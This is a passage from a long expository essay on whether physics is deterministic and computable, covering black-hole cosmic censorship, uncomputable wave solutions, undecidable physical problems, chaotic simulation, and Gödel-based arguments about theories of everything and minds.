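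That condition remained unproved for years, since the existing proofs covered only slow rotation or restricted kinds of disturbance. In June 2026, *Nonlinear stability of subextremal Kerr black holes* (Hintz, 2026) proved that a slightly disturbed Kerr hole settles down to a nearby Kerr hole for every a below M, and noted that the result of Dafermos and Luk no longer depends on an unproved assumption. In September, *Kerr stability in the full subextremal range* (Szeftel, 2026) gave a proof by another method that does not need the special structure Hintz requires of the data far from the hole.

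A continuous extension does not by itself count as a second future for determinism. *Scalar perturbations and strong cosmic censorship* (2026) points out that it may fail to satisfy Einstein's equations even in the averaged sense. If every extension fails in this way, the data have just one solution, which stops at the inner horizon, much as a smooth flow stops at a blow-up. But the traveller might not stop there. The same paper notes that an object may get through infinite curvature intact if the curvature is weak enough in the right sense. General relativity would then give no account of what happens to the traveller next.

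Two papers from the spring of 2026 show that the surviving horizon becomes singular. Luk and Sbierski (2026), in *The formation of a weak null singularity*, assume upper and lower bounds on how fast disturbances along the event horizon fade. They show that no extension of the metric across the inner horizon then has bounded slopes. Gurriaran reached a similar result by assuming a precise law for the fading. Earlier work had shown that the solution of a simpler, linear equation blows up. Luk and Sbierski prove that the difference between this solution and the true disturbance fades too quickly to cancel the blow-up.

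These theorems rule out the infinitely many smooth futures of Kerr's solution, at least across the part of the horizon they cover. They rely on assumptions about the fading that specialists expect to hold generically but have not proved. They also don't prove Christodoulou's version, because ruling out bounded slopes does not rule out every solution in the averaged sense. For example, a slope of 1/x^(1/4) is unbounded near x = 0, but the integral of its square there is finite.

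In *Black hole singularity is a surface not a point*, McMaken (2026) argues that the tiniest disturbance makes an inner horizon collapse into a singular surface where time ends, as it does in Schwarzschild's hole. Dafermos and Luk's theorem implies that, for classical gravity in empty space, this can't happen to the whole inner horizon. But McMaken also includes quantum disturbances, which the theorem leaves out, and Dafermos and Luk think that when a star collapses, part of the boundary may be of Schwarzschild's kind. Such collapse is hard to analyse even in simplified models. The weakest version of the conjecture is still open for the collapse of charged, perfectly spherical matter, according to *Asymptotically flat black holes with a singular Cauchy horizon* (2025).

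### Charged black holes in an expanding universe

All of this depends on disturbances fading slowly. But in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, as ours is, they fade exponentially, as e^(−αv). *A note on Strong Cosmic Censorship and its violation* (Chrysostomou, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a competition between a redshift from the expansion and the blueshift inside the black hole.

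The earlier substitution turns e^(−αv) into x^β, where β = α/κ. The slope is then proportional to x^(β−1), and its square has a finite integral if β exceeds ½. In that case, the blueshift is too weak to make even Christodoulou's version hold.

In *Quasinormal modes and Strong Cosmic Censorship* (2017, published 2018), Cardoso and colleagues calculated α for charged black holes from the rates at which their vibrations die away. They found that α is above ½ for holes close to the maximum possible charge. The equations would then have more than one continuation, and this happens over a range of charges, so it isn't an isolated case.

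For rotating black holes, Dias, Eperon and colleagues (2018), in *Strong cosmic censorship in de Sitter space*, found support for the conjecture: at every rotation rate below the maximum, some vibrations die away slowly enough for the blueshift to outweigh their decay. For charged holes, Mo, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Strong cosmic censorship for the massless charged scalar field*, gave the disturbance its own charge and found that this limited the violations to holes extremely close to the maximum charge. Chrysostomou and colleagues still find a range in which the conjecture consistently fails. These calculations describe ripples on a fixed background, and real black holes probably have very little charge, since they attract charges of the opposite sign. The failure is therefore more a problem for the theory than a prediction about any known object.

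### The hole argument

Another argument, known as the hole argument, would, if sound, make general relativity indeterministic everywhere. Einstein devised it in 1913, and Earman and Norton revived it in 1987. The "hole" is a chosen region of spacetime, not a black hole.

Given any solution of Einstein's equations, we can smoothly move all the fields in the hole, including the metric, to different points and leave everything outside unchanged. The result is another solution, because the equations hold however we label the points. The two solutions agree on a slice before the hole, but two light rays that cross at point P in one cross at point Q in the other. If P and Q have identities independent of the fields, the data on the slice do not determine whether the rays cross at P or Q.

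Yet every distance, clock reading and collision is the same in both. Most philosophers conclude that the two solutions describe one situation, and that a point of spacetime has no identity apart from what happens there and how it relates to other points. Earman and Norton used the argument against the view that points exist in their own right. They thought determinism might well fail, but that if it does, it should fail for a reason in physics. In the theorem of Choquet-Bruhat and Geroch, such solutions already count as one. The many extensions of Kerr's solution do not, because travellers who entered different extensions could measure different things.

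### The end of an endless computation

The companion's flashes suggest a way to solve the halting problem. Suppose the companion is a computer that runs one program, for ever if necessary, and sends a single flash if the program halts. The traveller falls towards the inner horizon of an undisturbed Kerr hole. By the time they reach it, the computer's entire endless history lies in their past. If they have seen no flash, the program never halts.

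Philosophers call a spacetime that allows this a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, who studied the idea around 1990. By definition, it contains an endless path along which a traveller can, at any moment, send a signal to one particular event, which someone else can reach in a finite time. If such a set-up worked, it would be a counterexample to the physical Church-Turing thesis.

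There are good reasons to think it would not work. The computer would need unlimited memory and energy, and it would have to run forever without breaking down. A flash sent late enough would arrive with enough energy to destroy the traveller, and blueshifted light from everything else that had fallen in would arrive too. If Luk and Sbierski's assumptions hold, the inner horizon of a disturbed hole is also singular. According to Stephen Hawking's 1974 calculation, black holes slowly evaporate, so the hole would not last long enough for an endless computation.

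Earman and Norton raised a further difficulty in 1993. The traveller always learns the answer on or beyond the edge of the predicted region, so the data on the slice can't guarantee that a flash seen there came from the computer.

### Brains outside black holes

A brain on Earth is in weak gravity, far from any inner horizon, and nothing that happens inside a black hole can affect it. A separate conjecture, weak cosmic censorship, concerns whether every such failure of determinism stays hidden in this way. It holds that gravitational collapse from generic initial data does not produce singularities that distant observers can see. Hintz and Szeftel have in effect confirmed this for spacetimes close to a Kerr black hole, but the general case is open. Van de Moortel mentions computer simulations of spherical collapse in which smooth initial data lead to visible singularities, though these may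 need exceptional starting conditions.

An argument about the mind may need only the claim that a brain's surroundings fix what the brain will do next, and nothing inside a black hole counts against that. But Laplace's claim covered the whole universe. Dafermos and Luk say that if determinism is a basic property of general relativity, it shouldn't depend on people choosing to stay out of black holes. By that standard, nobody yet knows whether the theory is deterministic, even for generic data, because Christodoulou's version of the conjecture remains unproved for rotating black holes.

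## Can physical processes be computed?

World B, the toy universe with the halting problem in its law, is deterministic, but no machine can calculate its whole history. The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that in the actual world, unlike World B, a Turing machine could calculate whatever a physical system does.

Copeland and colleagues distinguish three versions of the claim that physical processes can be computed. The modest version covers only systems that compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a user of such a system must, among other things, be able to choose the input, read the output without error and repeat the run. The bold version is that a Turing machine can simulate the behaviour of every physical system to any accuracy. The super-bold version also requires that a machine could answer every question about that behaviour, including questions with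 no time limit, such as whether the solar system is stable. An uncomputable process that was useless as a computer would refute the bold version but not the modest one.

### Zuse, Gandy and Penrose

In 1969 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed that the universe is a digital computer, a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. This is a much stronger claim than that the universe is computable, since something can be computable without being a computer. Copeland and colleagues object that every computation needs hardware, and they find no good account of what the universe's hardware could be. If Zuse is right, everything physicists know about is a pattern within the computation, so the hardware must be outside known physics.

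In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy made a narrower claim about deterministic machines with discrete parts. He assumed that the parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light, so only a limited number of neighbours can affect a part in one step. Under these and a few further conditions, he proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever such a machine does, even if any number of its parts change at once.

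Copeland and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Gandy's proof assumes that each stage follows from the stage just before it. That assumption fails for the traveller who falls into a rotating black hole while a computer outside runs for ever. If the program never halts, the traveller's final answer depends on the computer's whole run, which has no last stage. There are good reasons to doubt this set-up could work, but Gandy's two physical assumptions don't rule it out.

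Penrose holds that physics is partly uncomputable and that the human brain makes use of this. He argues for this view from Gödel's theorems, and expects the uncomputable part to come from a future theory that goes beyond quantum mechanics. Copeland and colleagues reject his argument but think his view could still be true. They know of no empirical evidence for it, and none against the bold version of the physical Church-Turing thesis.

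### A wave with an uncomputable height

For the simplest laws, determinism and computability go together. When a force meets Lipschitz's condition, Newton's equation has one solution, and the standard proof also gives a way to calculate it, which is to put a rough guess into the equation, get a better guess out, and repeat. Earman's *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* (1986) notes that the Lipschitz constant K helps determine how many rounds a given accuracy needs. A computable law and a computable starting state therefore give a computable solution. This can fail without the condition. In 1979 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a computable equation that has many solutions, none of them computable.

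In 1981 they found uncomputability in an equation that has only one solution for each start. This was the wave equation,

∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z²,

which describes sound and light, among other things. Here u is the height of the wave at each point, and the units make the wave's speed 1. Pour-El and Richards constructed a starting wave whose height a Turing machine can calculate everywhere to any accuracy. At a later time, which is itself a computable number, the height at a computable place is a number that no Turing machine can calculate.

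Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions*, show the mechanism with a wave that starts at rest and looks the same in every direction. Its starting height at distance r from the centre is q(r). What reaches the centre at time t comes from the whole sphere at distance t. The solution formula takes the average starting height on that sphere, which is q(t), multiplies it by t, and then takes the rate of change. The height at the centre is therefore

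u = q(t) + t·q′(t),

where q′ is the slope of q. At t = 1 this is q(1) + q′(1). If q is computable but its slope at 1 is not, the height at the centre at time 1 is not computable either.

It may seem odd that a computable function can have an uncomputable slope, but we can build one from the halting problem. Number all the programs. If program *n* halts after *s* steps, add to q the ripple

4⁻ⁿ · 2⁻ˢ · sin(2ˢ(r − 1)).

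A program that never halts adds nothing to q. To calculate q to within 2⁻ᵏ, a machine can run the first *k* programs for *k* steps each and ignore the rest, because the ripples it misses are too low to matter. But the ripple for program *n* has slope 4⁻ⁿ at r = 1, however long the program took to halt, so the slope of q there is the sum of 4⁻ⁿ over all the programs that halt. In base 4, the *n*th digit of this number is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it doesn't, so a machine that could calculate it could solve the halting problem. Every ripple has height zero at r = 1, so the height of the wave at the centre at time 1 is also this number.

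The trick does not work in one dimension, because the formula for the wave does not contain a slope. A wave that starts at rest splits into two copies of half the height, which travel in opposite directions.

### What counts as a small error

The result depends on how the accuracy of a wave's description is defined. Pour-El and Richards treated two waves as close if their heights nearly agree everywhere. By that standard, the ripple from a program that runs for a long time before halting is negligible at the start, but it adds 4⁻ⁿ to the height when it converges on the centre. In a chaotic system, a small enough starting error stays small until any given time, but here no limit on the error in the starting heights can guarantee that the error stays small even until time 1.

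The energy of a wave depends on its slopes, so two waves with nearly the same heights can have very different energies. In 1983 Pour-El and Richards showed that if error is measured by energy, a computable starting wave always leads to computable later waves. Weihrauch and Zhong's *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (1999) proved that a machine can calculate the later heights if it receives the starting slopes as well as the starting heights. It also proved computability for a family of measures that average over space. Once slopes are counted, the starting wave in the 1981 example is already uncomputable.

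Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, asked whether anyone could use a non-computable wave to compute something a Turing machine cannot. Nobody could prepare the starting wave exactly, because this would take infinitely many measurements. Someone could prepare a series of waves whose heights match it ever more closely, but the results at time 1 need not approach any value. If their slopes also matched ever more closely, the results would approach the correct value, but no machine could work out which slopes to prepare.

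Myrvold's *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* relies on a theorem of Pour-El and Richards. Under mild conditions, a linear equation turns every computable initial state into a computable solution if and only if the solution depends continuously on the initial state, meaning that small enough errors have small effects. Without this continuity, no measurement of the initial state is accurate enough for a useful prediction, so an experiment could not check an uncomputable value.

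Physicists had reasons to care about a wave's energy long before anyone asked about computability, so there are grounds for measuring error by energy besides getting the desired answer. Earman still admits that there is an "annoying vagueness" about which measures are appropriate. The ripples are also unphysical. If r is in metres, the ripple from a program that halts after 40 steps is already much narrower than an atom. The 1981 result shows that a deterministic law can turn a computable initial state into an uncomputable one, at least by one reasonable definition, but it gives little reason to think that real waves do this.

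### Materials and flows that encode a computation

Physics can raise undecidable questions even when no uncomputable numbers are involved. If a system can act as a Turing machine, a question about its long-run fate may be equivalent to the halting problem. Myrvold mentions designs for Turing machines made of colliding billiard balls. Suppose a ball in one of these machines drops into a pocket when the program halts. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether the ball will ever drop. But anyone can find out whether it drops within the first thousand collisions by working through them one at a time.

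In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram wrote that one can always calculate what a physical system does by simulating each step, and that much of theoretical physics is a search for quicker methods. An endless run can't be simulated to the end, so answering a question about the whole run requires a shortcut, and sometimes none exists.

The best-known example concerns the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material from its lowest energy level to the next. Some materials have no gap, so they can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf studied endless flat lattices of atoms in which each atom affects only those near it. They proved that no single procedure can always determine from a description of these interactions whether the lattice has a gap.

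They designed the interactions so that the lattice's lowest-energy state contains a record of a Turing machine's run, and a larger lattice has room for a longer run. Halting adds energy, which turns a gapless lattice into a gapped one. A lattice may therefore look gapless at every size tried so far but become gapped at a larger one. Copeland and colleagues quote the team's statement that the size at which this happens is uncomputable. For any finite lattice, though, a computer can calculate the energy levels to any desired accuracy, because they come from a finite table of numbers.

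Cubitt and his co-authors acknowledge that the model is highly artificial. Copeland and colleagues add that the problem might become decidable if each atom had only a realistic number of possible states.

The physicists Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved a similar result in 2021 about thermalisation, the process by which an isolated system settles into equilibrium, as hot and cold water do when they mix. They showed that for infinite chains of quantum particles in which each particle affects only its neighbours, no procedure can always determine whether a given quantity will settle at its equilibrium value. This is because the particles can simulate a Turing machine, and the value at which the quantity settles depends on whether the machine halts.

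Fluids can also compute. In 2021 the mathematicians Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas showed that a steady flow without viscosity, in a specially curved three-dimensional space, can imitate any Turing machine. The digits of a particle's starting position encode the machine's tape, and the flow eventually carries the particle into a certain region only if the machine halts. For a long tape, the starting position would have to be set to within much less than the width of a molecule.

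In 2012, Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin showed that no procedure can always determine whether a repeated quantum measurement has an impossible sequence of outcomes. The corresponding classical problem is decidable.

All these results count against the super-bold thesis, at least for idealised systems. They don't affect the bold thesis, because a machine can still simulate each system of any given size for any given time.

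### The doubling map

Chaos raises a different doubt about simulation. The doubling map is a simple chaotic system whose state is a number x between 0 and 1. At each step, x doubles and loses any whole-number part, which is usually written x → 2x mod 1. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step deletes the first digit after the point. For instance, 0.8125, which is 0.1101 in binary, becomes 0.101, then 0.01, then 0.1, and then 0, where it stays.

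Any number with 53 binary digits after the point therefore reaches exactly 0 within 53 steps. But the binary digits of almost every real number never settle into all 0s or all 1s, so the number never reaches 0. A typical one is below ½ half the time and above ½ the other half, in no regular order.

Repeatedly doubling 0.1 and dropping the whole part gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, and then 0.2 again, repeating forever. A computer using the usual 64-bit format reaches 0 at step 55 instead. It can't store 0.1 exactly, because the binary digits of 0.1 never end, so it stores a nearby number with 55 binary digits after the point. This is the only error, since doubling and dropping the whole part are both exact.

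Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, has used this map and others to warn against trusting digital simulations of chaos. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, writes that the simulated behaviour can be qualitatively wrong when the multiplier is an even whole number, as it is here, and that using more digits doesn't fix this. For other multipliers, the simulation may look plausible but contain significant errors.

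*On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (Ah-Weng and Coveney, 2026) tests four chaotic maps on all of the more than one billion numbers between 0 and 1 in the common 32-bit format. Under the doubling map, every number reached 0 within 149 steps. The smallest took longest because the format gives them extra binary places. Under the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), rounding made different paths merge, leaving fewer than a million distinct numbers after 100 steps. The computed long-run averages got closer to the true ones for 95 steps, then got worse until the error was about 200 times as large.

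Coveney is right that a long simulation can give the wrong statistics without any obvious sign of trouble, but the error comes from using a fixed number of digits. A Turing machine can add digits as it goes. To find the state after a million steps from a computable start, it computes the first million digits of the starting value, discards them, and then computes enough further digits to reach the required accuracy. Highfield's point that more digits don't help is true only if the number of digits is fixed in advance.

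The doubling map is also an extreme case, because it multiplies by two and computers store numbers in binary. A computer that stored decimal digits would follow the path of 0.1 correctly forever. *When Chaos Meets Computers* found similar failures in the related tent map, but cautioned that the results don't carry over directly to most chaotic systems.

In many such systems, a theorem guarantees that some true path from a slightly different starting point stays close to the computed one. Mathematicians call this shadowing. Shadowing doesn't fully answer Coveney, because the true path may be unusual. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) points out that every computed path must eventually repeat, since a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. In the paper's examples, the longest cycle grows roughly as the square root of how many numbers are available. For the 64-bit numbers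 between 0 and 1, that is about two billion steps.

Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest averaging over many short runs instead of using one long run. They acknowledge that weather and climate models have given good results using numbers with few digits, perhaps because models with many variables have far more possible states. It is a further question whether a simulated mind would need to reproduce chaos this exactly.

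### Do exact starting values exist?

In the doubling map, the binary digits of the starting value determine the system's entire future. If only the first 100 digits were fixed, x could be either above or below ½ after the hundredth step.

A typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so it contains an infinite amount of information. The Swiss physicist Nicolas Gisin argues that a finite region of space can't hold that much, so a particle's position can't have infinitely many digits. He thinks the missing digits come into existence by chance as time passes, and in a chaotic system they soon make a visible difference. Classical physics would then be indeterministic, but its predictions would stay the same, because nobody could have measured those digits.

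The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports Gisin. If physical quantities are real numbers, almost all of them are uncomputable, and even an ordinary change of speed turns one uncomputable number into another. This would make the bold thesis trivially false. The digits of a single length could even encode every answer to the halting problem. But according to the entry, there is no evidence that anyone can measure or prepare a quantity with unlimited precision, so such a length would be useless as a computer.

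However, a digit may exist even if no one can measure it. The usual version of classical mechanics assumes exact positions, and Gisin replaces this assumption with another that fits the same observations. The result is a second, indeterministic theory, which doesn't show that the original theory is indeterministic. The best-known limits on how much information a region can hold come from quantum theory and gravity, so it is unclear why they should decide how to interpret a theory that leaves out quantum effects.

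Finite information does not require chance. Each cell of Zuse's universe holds a finite amount of information, and a rule determines its next state. A number with infinitely many digits can also contain little information, since a short program can generate every digit of π. If every starting value were computable, each would contain only finite information, and the future could still be fixed.

### Quantum evolution and random sequences

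Between measurements, a quantum system follows Schrödinger's equation, which keeps the distance between any two wave functions constant. A small error in the initial wave function therefore stays the same size, whereas in a chaotic system it would grow. This kind of continuous dependence on the initial state preserves computability, according to Pour-El and Richards's theorem. Weihrauch also reports a proof by Zhong that a Turing machine can compute how a single particle's wave function evolves, even when an outside force acts on the particle.

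The difficulty in simulating quantum systems is the amount of computation required. Describing *n* particles that each have two basic states can take 2ⁿ coefficients. For 50 particles that is about a thousand trillion, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer avoids writing out this list, and for some problems it is much faster than any known ordinary method. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard quantum computers can't compute anything a Turing machine can't.

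Classical physics, like quantum mechanics, can take a lot of computation to simulate. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) considers the one-dimensional wave equation, whose solutions are always computable if the starting state is. For some smooth starting states that a computer can calculate quickly, it can't quickly calculate the wave's height at a later time, unless certain counting problems are much easier than most computer scientists believe.

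If measurement outcomes are truly random, however, an endless sequence of them is almost surely uncomputable. Suppose someone measures a series of atoms for ever and records a 0 or a 1 each time, with equal chances. The probability that the first N results match the output of any given program is 1 in 2ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so the probability that the endless sequence matches the output of any of them is also zero.

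Taken literally, the bold thesis is therefore false if quantum chance is real and the series never ends. This does not refute the modest thesis, because nobody can use the atoms to answer a question chosen in advance, and a second run would give different results. As in world C, a machine can still calculate the chance of each result.

### Determinism and the axioms of set theory

All the proofs in this area rely on background axioms for mathematics. Mathematicians normally use the axioms called ZFC, which leave some questions about infinite sets of real numbers unanswered. The philosopher Clarke-Doane argues in *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2026, first circulated in September 2025) that the answers to these questions can affect whether a physical theory counts as deterministic.

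Clarke-Doane compares two ways of extending ZFC. One adds the axiom V = L, which allows only sets that a certain step-by-step construction produces. The other adds axioms about very large infinite sets. The two lead to different conclusions about whether some sets of real numbers are measurable, meaning that they have a definite size, such as a length or a probability.

In one example, whether a system has one stable equilibrium or two depends on which axioms of set theory are assumed. The system's energy is z⁴ − γz², where γ is −1 if every set in a certain list is measurable and +1 otherwise. With the large-set axioms, γ is −1 and the energy is lowest only at z = 0. With V = L, γ is +1 and the energy is lowest at z = ±1/√2.

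This example proves little about physics, because no real material has a constant defined this way. Once γ has a numerical value, ordinary algebra gives the number of equilibria. Clarke-Doane offers such cases only as thought experiments, like Norton's dome.

The main argument concerns claims such as "almost every starting state has one future", which make sense only if the set of such states is measurable. Clarke-Doane considers an infinite three-dimensional lattice of magnets that follows a fixed updating rule, and proves that under the large-set axioms, the set of starting states that lead to a certain kind of long-run behaviour is measurable for every choice of probabilities. Under V = L, the set is not measurable for at least one choice.

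A second theorem concerns the inner horizon of a rotating black hole, where spacetime can continue in many ways. It shows that the axioms affect whether there is a definable rule for picking one standard description of each continuation. The existence of a continuation is less sensitive to the axioms.

Neither theorem shows that a particular starting state has one future under some axioms and several under others. Clarke-Doane also grants that the magnet theorem does not show a failure for the probabilities physicists use. That theorem also requires an infinite lattice, and for a finite number of magnets the two sets of axioms give the same result.

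## Do Gödel's theorems limit physics or the mind?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that no computable set of rules can account for everything in nature, and that the universe therefore can't be a computer simulation. They generalize from undecidable questions about lattices and chains of particles. An older argument, made by Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, holds that no computer can match the human mind at mathematics. Both arguments rely on two theorems that Gödel published in 1931.

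### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check whether a string of formulas is a proof. Gödel's first theorem applies to any formal system F that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), has axioms that a procedure can list, and can express a modest amount of arithmetic with whole numbers, including both addition and multiplication. Every such system has a statement in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute.

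The theorem doesn't apply to some useful theories because they don't meet the last condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists arithmetic with addition alone, Euclidean geometry, and a theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication, all of which are complete. Even with both operations, the theory of the real numbers doesn't meet the condition, because the whole numbers can't be defined in its language.

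For the proof, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. A claim about proofs then becomes a claim about numbers, which F can express. Gödel used this to construct a sentence G for which F proves the equivalence

G ↔ "F has no proof of G".

Suppose F proved G. A machine could check the proof, and F can reproduce the check, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. By the equivalence, F would then prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, which means G is true. F can't refute G either, under a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

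F can carry out enough of this reasoning to prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Neither theorem produces a truth that nobody could ever prove. Anyone can add G to F as an axiom, and the new system proves G in one line. But the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does every system made by repeating this step.

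### A theory of everything as a formal system

General relativity breaks down at singularities, and many physicists expect a quantum theory of gravity to explain how spacetime arises from something deeper. Faizal and colleagues treat this future theory as a formal system whose axioms are the basic laws, from which the existence of spacetime follows. They require the system to have finitely many axioms, express arithmetic, be consistent and cover all physical phenomena.

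They then apply three results from logic. Gödel's theorems imply that the system has true sentences it can't prove, and that it can't prove its own consistency. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the system's language picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. If one did, someone could construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is false. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved the third result, which concerns the complexity of a string of symbols, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. Each system has a limit, and it can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above that limit.

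Faizal and colleagues conclude that the laws need a supplement, a "truth predicate" T. T applies to truths that the formal system can't prove, and no procedure could list T's axioms. They think T is as much a part of nature as curved spacetime. A computer could reproduce the formal system but not T, so in their view the universe is "definitely not a simulation".

One possible objection is that physics is never a purely formal system, because a physical theory also needs procedures that give its symbols meaning, as Tamburini and Licata (2024) note in *Quantum collapse as undecidable proposition in an Everettian multiverse*. But if someone did write down the final laws as axioms, Gödel's theorem would probably apply to them, and they would be logically incomplete.

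It is much less clear that this incompleteness would leave out anything physical. Faizal and colleagues give the exact microscopic state of a black hole as an example of a fact that no derivation could reach. But the laws may leave that state open only because they don't specify initial conditions, just as Newton's laws don't entail where Mars is tonight without its position and velocity at an earlier time. The paper also formally defines truth only for sentences about whole numbers, and it doesn't show how to turn an unprovable one into a fact about a black hole.

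The paper misapplies Chaitin's theorem by treating it as proof that the system can't decide any sentence whose own complexity is above the limit. The theorem covers only statements about complexity. For example, the sentence stating that a particular number with a billion random digits equals itself is about as complex as the number, but any system of arithmetic proves it at once.

The paper cites undecidable problems, such as the spectral gap, as evidence that T exists in nature. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The incomplete algorithm* (2025), objects that nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity. The known examples all need something infinite, such as a lattice with infinitely many atoms. She considers the argument circular.

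### The Game of Life

The most serious problem is the step from unprovable truths to the impossibility of a simulation. Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that a limit on what a system can prove does not limit what a process following its rules can do, and gives the Game of Life as an example.

The game takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. A cell that is off switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The cells at the ends have only one each, so they switch off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they switch on. The row is now vertical, and the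 next step makes it horizontal again.

This pattern will clearly flip back and forth for ever. Other patterns act as Turing machines, and no procedure can determine the long-run fate of all of them. One could build a pattern that works through all the proofs of a formal system F and switches on a certain distant cell only if it finds a contradiction. If F is consistent, that cell never comes on, but F can't prove that it stays off, because that would amount to proving F's own consistency.

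Yet a computer can run the pattern for any number of steps, because each step requires only counting neighbours. The distant cell also stays off in the computer's version. The simulation therefore gets the unprovable fact right without proving it, and it doesn't need a truth predicate to do so. In an online discussion of the paper, *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025), a commenter called djbinder made the same objection in November.

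Redden argues that a simulation would fail only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. World B, whose law contains the halting problem, is a universe of this kind. Redden adds that the Church-Turing thesis explains why nobody has shown such processes to be physically possible. That goes too far, since the physical version of the thesis is the claim in dispute. But without a known example of such a process, the conclusion of Faizal and colleagues is unsupported.

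Even an uncomputable universe might be a simulation. Faizal and colleagues assume that the simulating machine could compute only what a Turing machine can. That assumption would need a separate defence if the machine existed outside the universe, under different laws.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) have since clarified their position in *Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, though without mentioning Redden. They were responding to a sympathetic letter of the same title by Khan (2026), who worried that readers would take "non-algorithmic understanding" to mean human understanding. They reply that T belongs to nature and is "consciousness-like" only in its structure, because it makes real the truths that no algorithm can certify.

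In the reply, Faizal and colleagues also argue that reality either contains non-algorithmic truths that go beyond any computation or is inconsistent. They choose the first option because inconsistency would erase the difference between true and false physical claims. The Game of Life illustrates a third possibility. It is an objective fact about the grid that the distant cell never comes on, whether or not anyone can prove it, but the rules and the starting pattern are enough to make it a fact.

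### Lucas's argument about minds

The 2025 paper also appeals to the argument, which Lucas published in 1961, that human understanding goes beyond computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning. If a machine produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules, its output matches the theorems of some formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce but a human can see is true, so the machine is not an adequate model of the human mind. Adding that sentence as an axiom doesn't help, because the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence.

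Lucas claims that every machine misses at least one truth that a mind can reach, not that minds are better than machines at mathematics in general. The computer-checked proofs that AI systems found in 2026, such as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, therefore do not affect the strict argument, because they are proofs in a formal system and Lucas agrees that machines can produce those.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that the argument fails. The standard objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Gödel showed that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, a human would have to see that F is consistent, and there is no reason to think humans can always do this.

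Even experts can't always tell whether a system of their own design is consistent. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorems would not apply to a system Church had invented. Two other logicians later proved that system inconsistent. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to Penrose, Aaronson describes his own judgement of consistency as trial and error. He would bet his left leg that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him too. When a certain very strong axiom about infinite sets is added, he says "Beats me". Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from guessing in the same fallible way.

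People may also be inconsistent, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, and people don't. But someone can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, and with little harm. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley raised a different objection to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but few would conclude that their minds are of a different kind from his.

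Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. A brain's rules could be too complicated for anyone to write down the Gödel sentence for them. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. But if the helpers contribute something the person's own rules don't contain, success shows only that the group can do more than the person can alone.

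Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, because he thought reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. But he accepted that his theorems alone did not establish this, and Krajewski (2020) agrees in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*.

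### Penrose's version

Penrose tried to repair the argument in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. He first argued that if a formal system F captured human mathematical reasoning, mathematicians could inspect its axioms and rules and see that they were sound, meaning that they lead only to truths. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers objected that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which would look nothing like a short list of axioms, and that nobody could tell by inspection whether such a system was sound.

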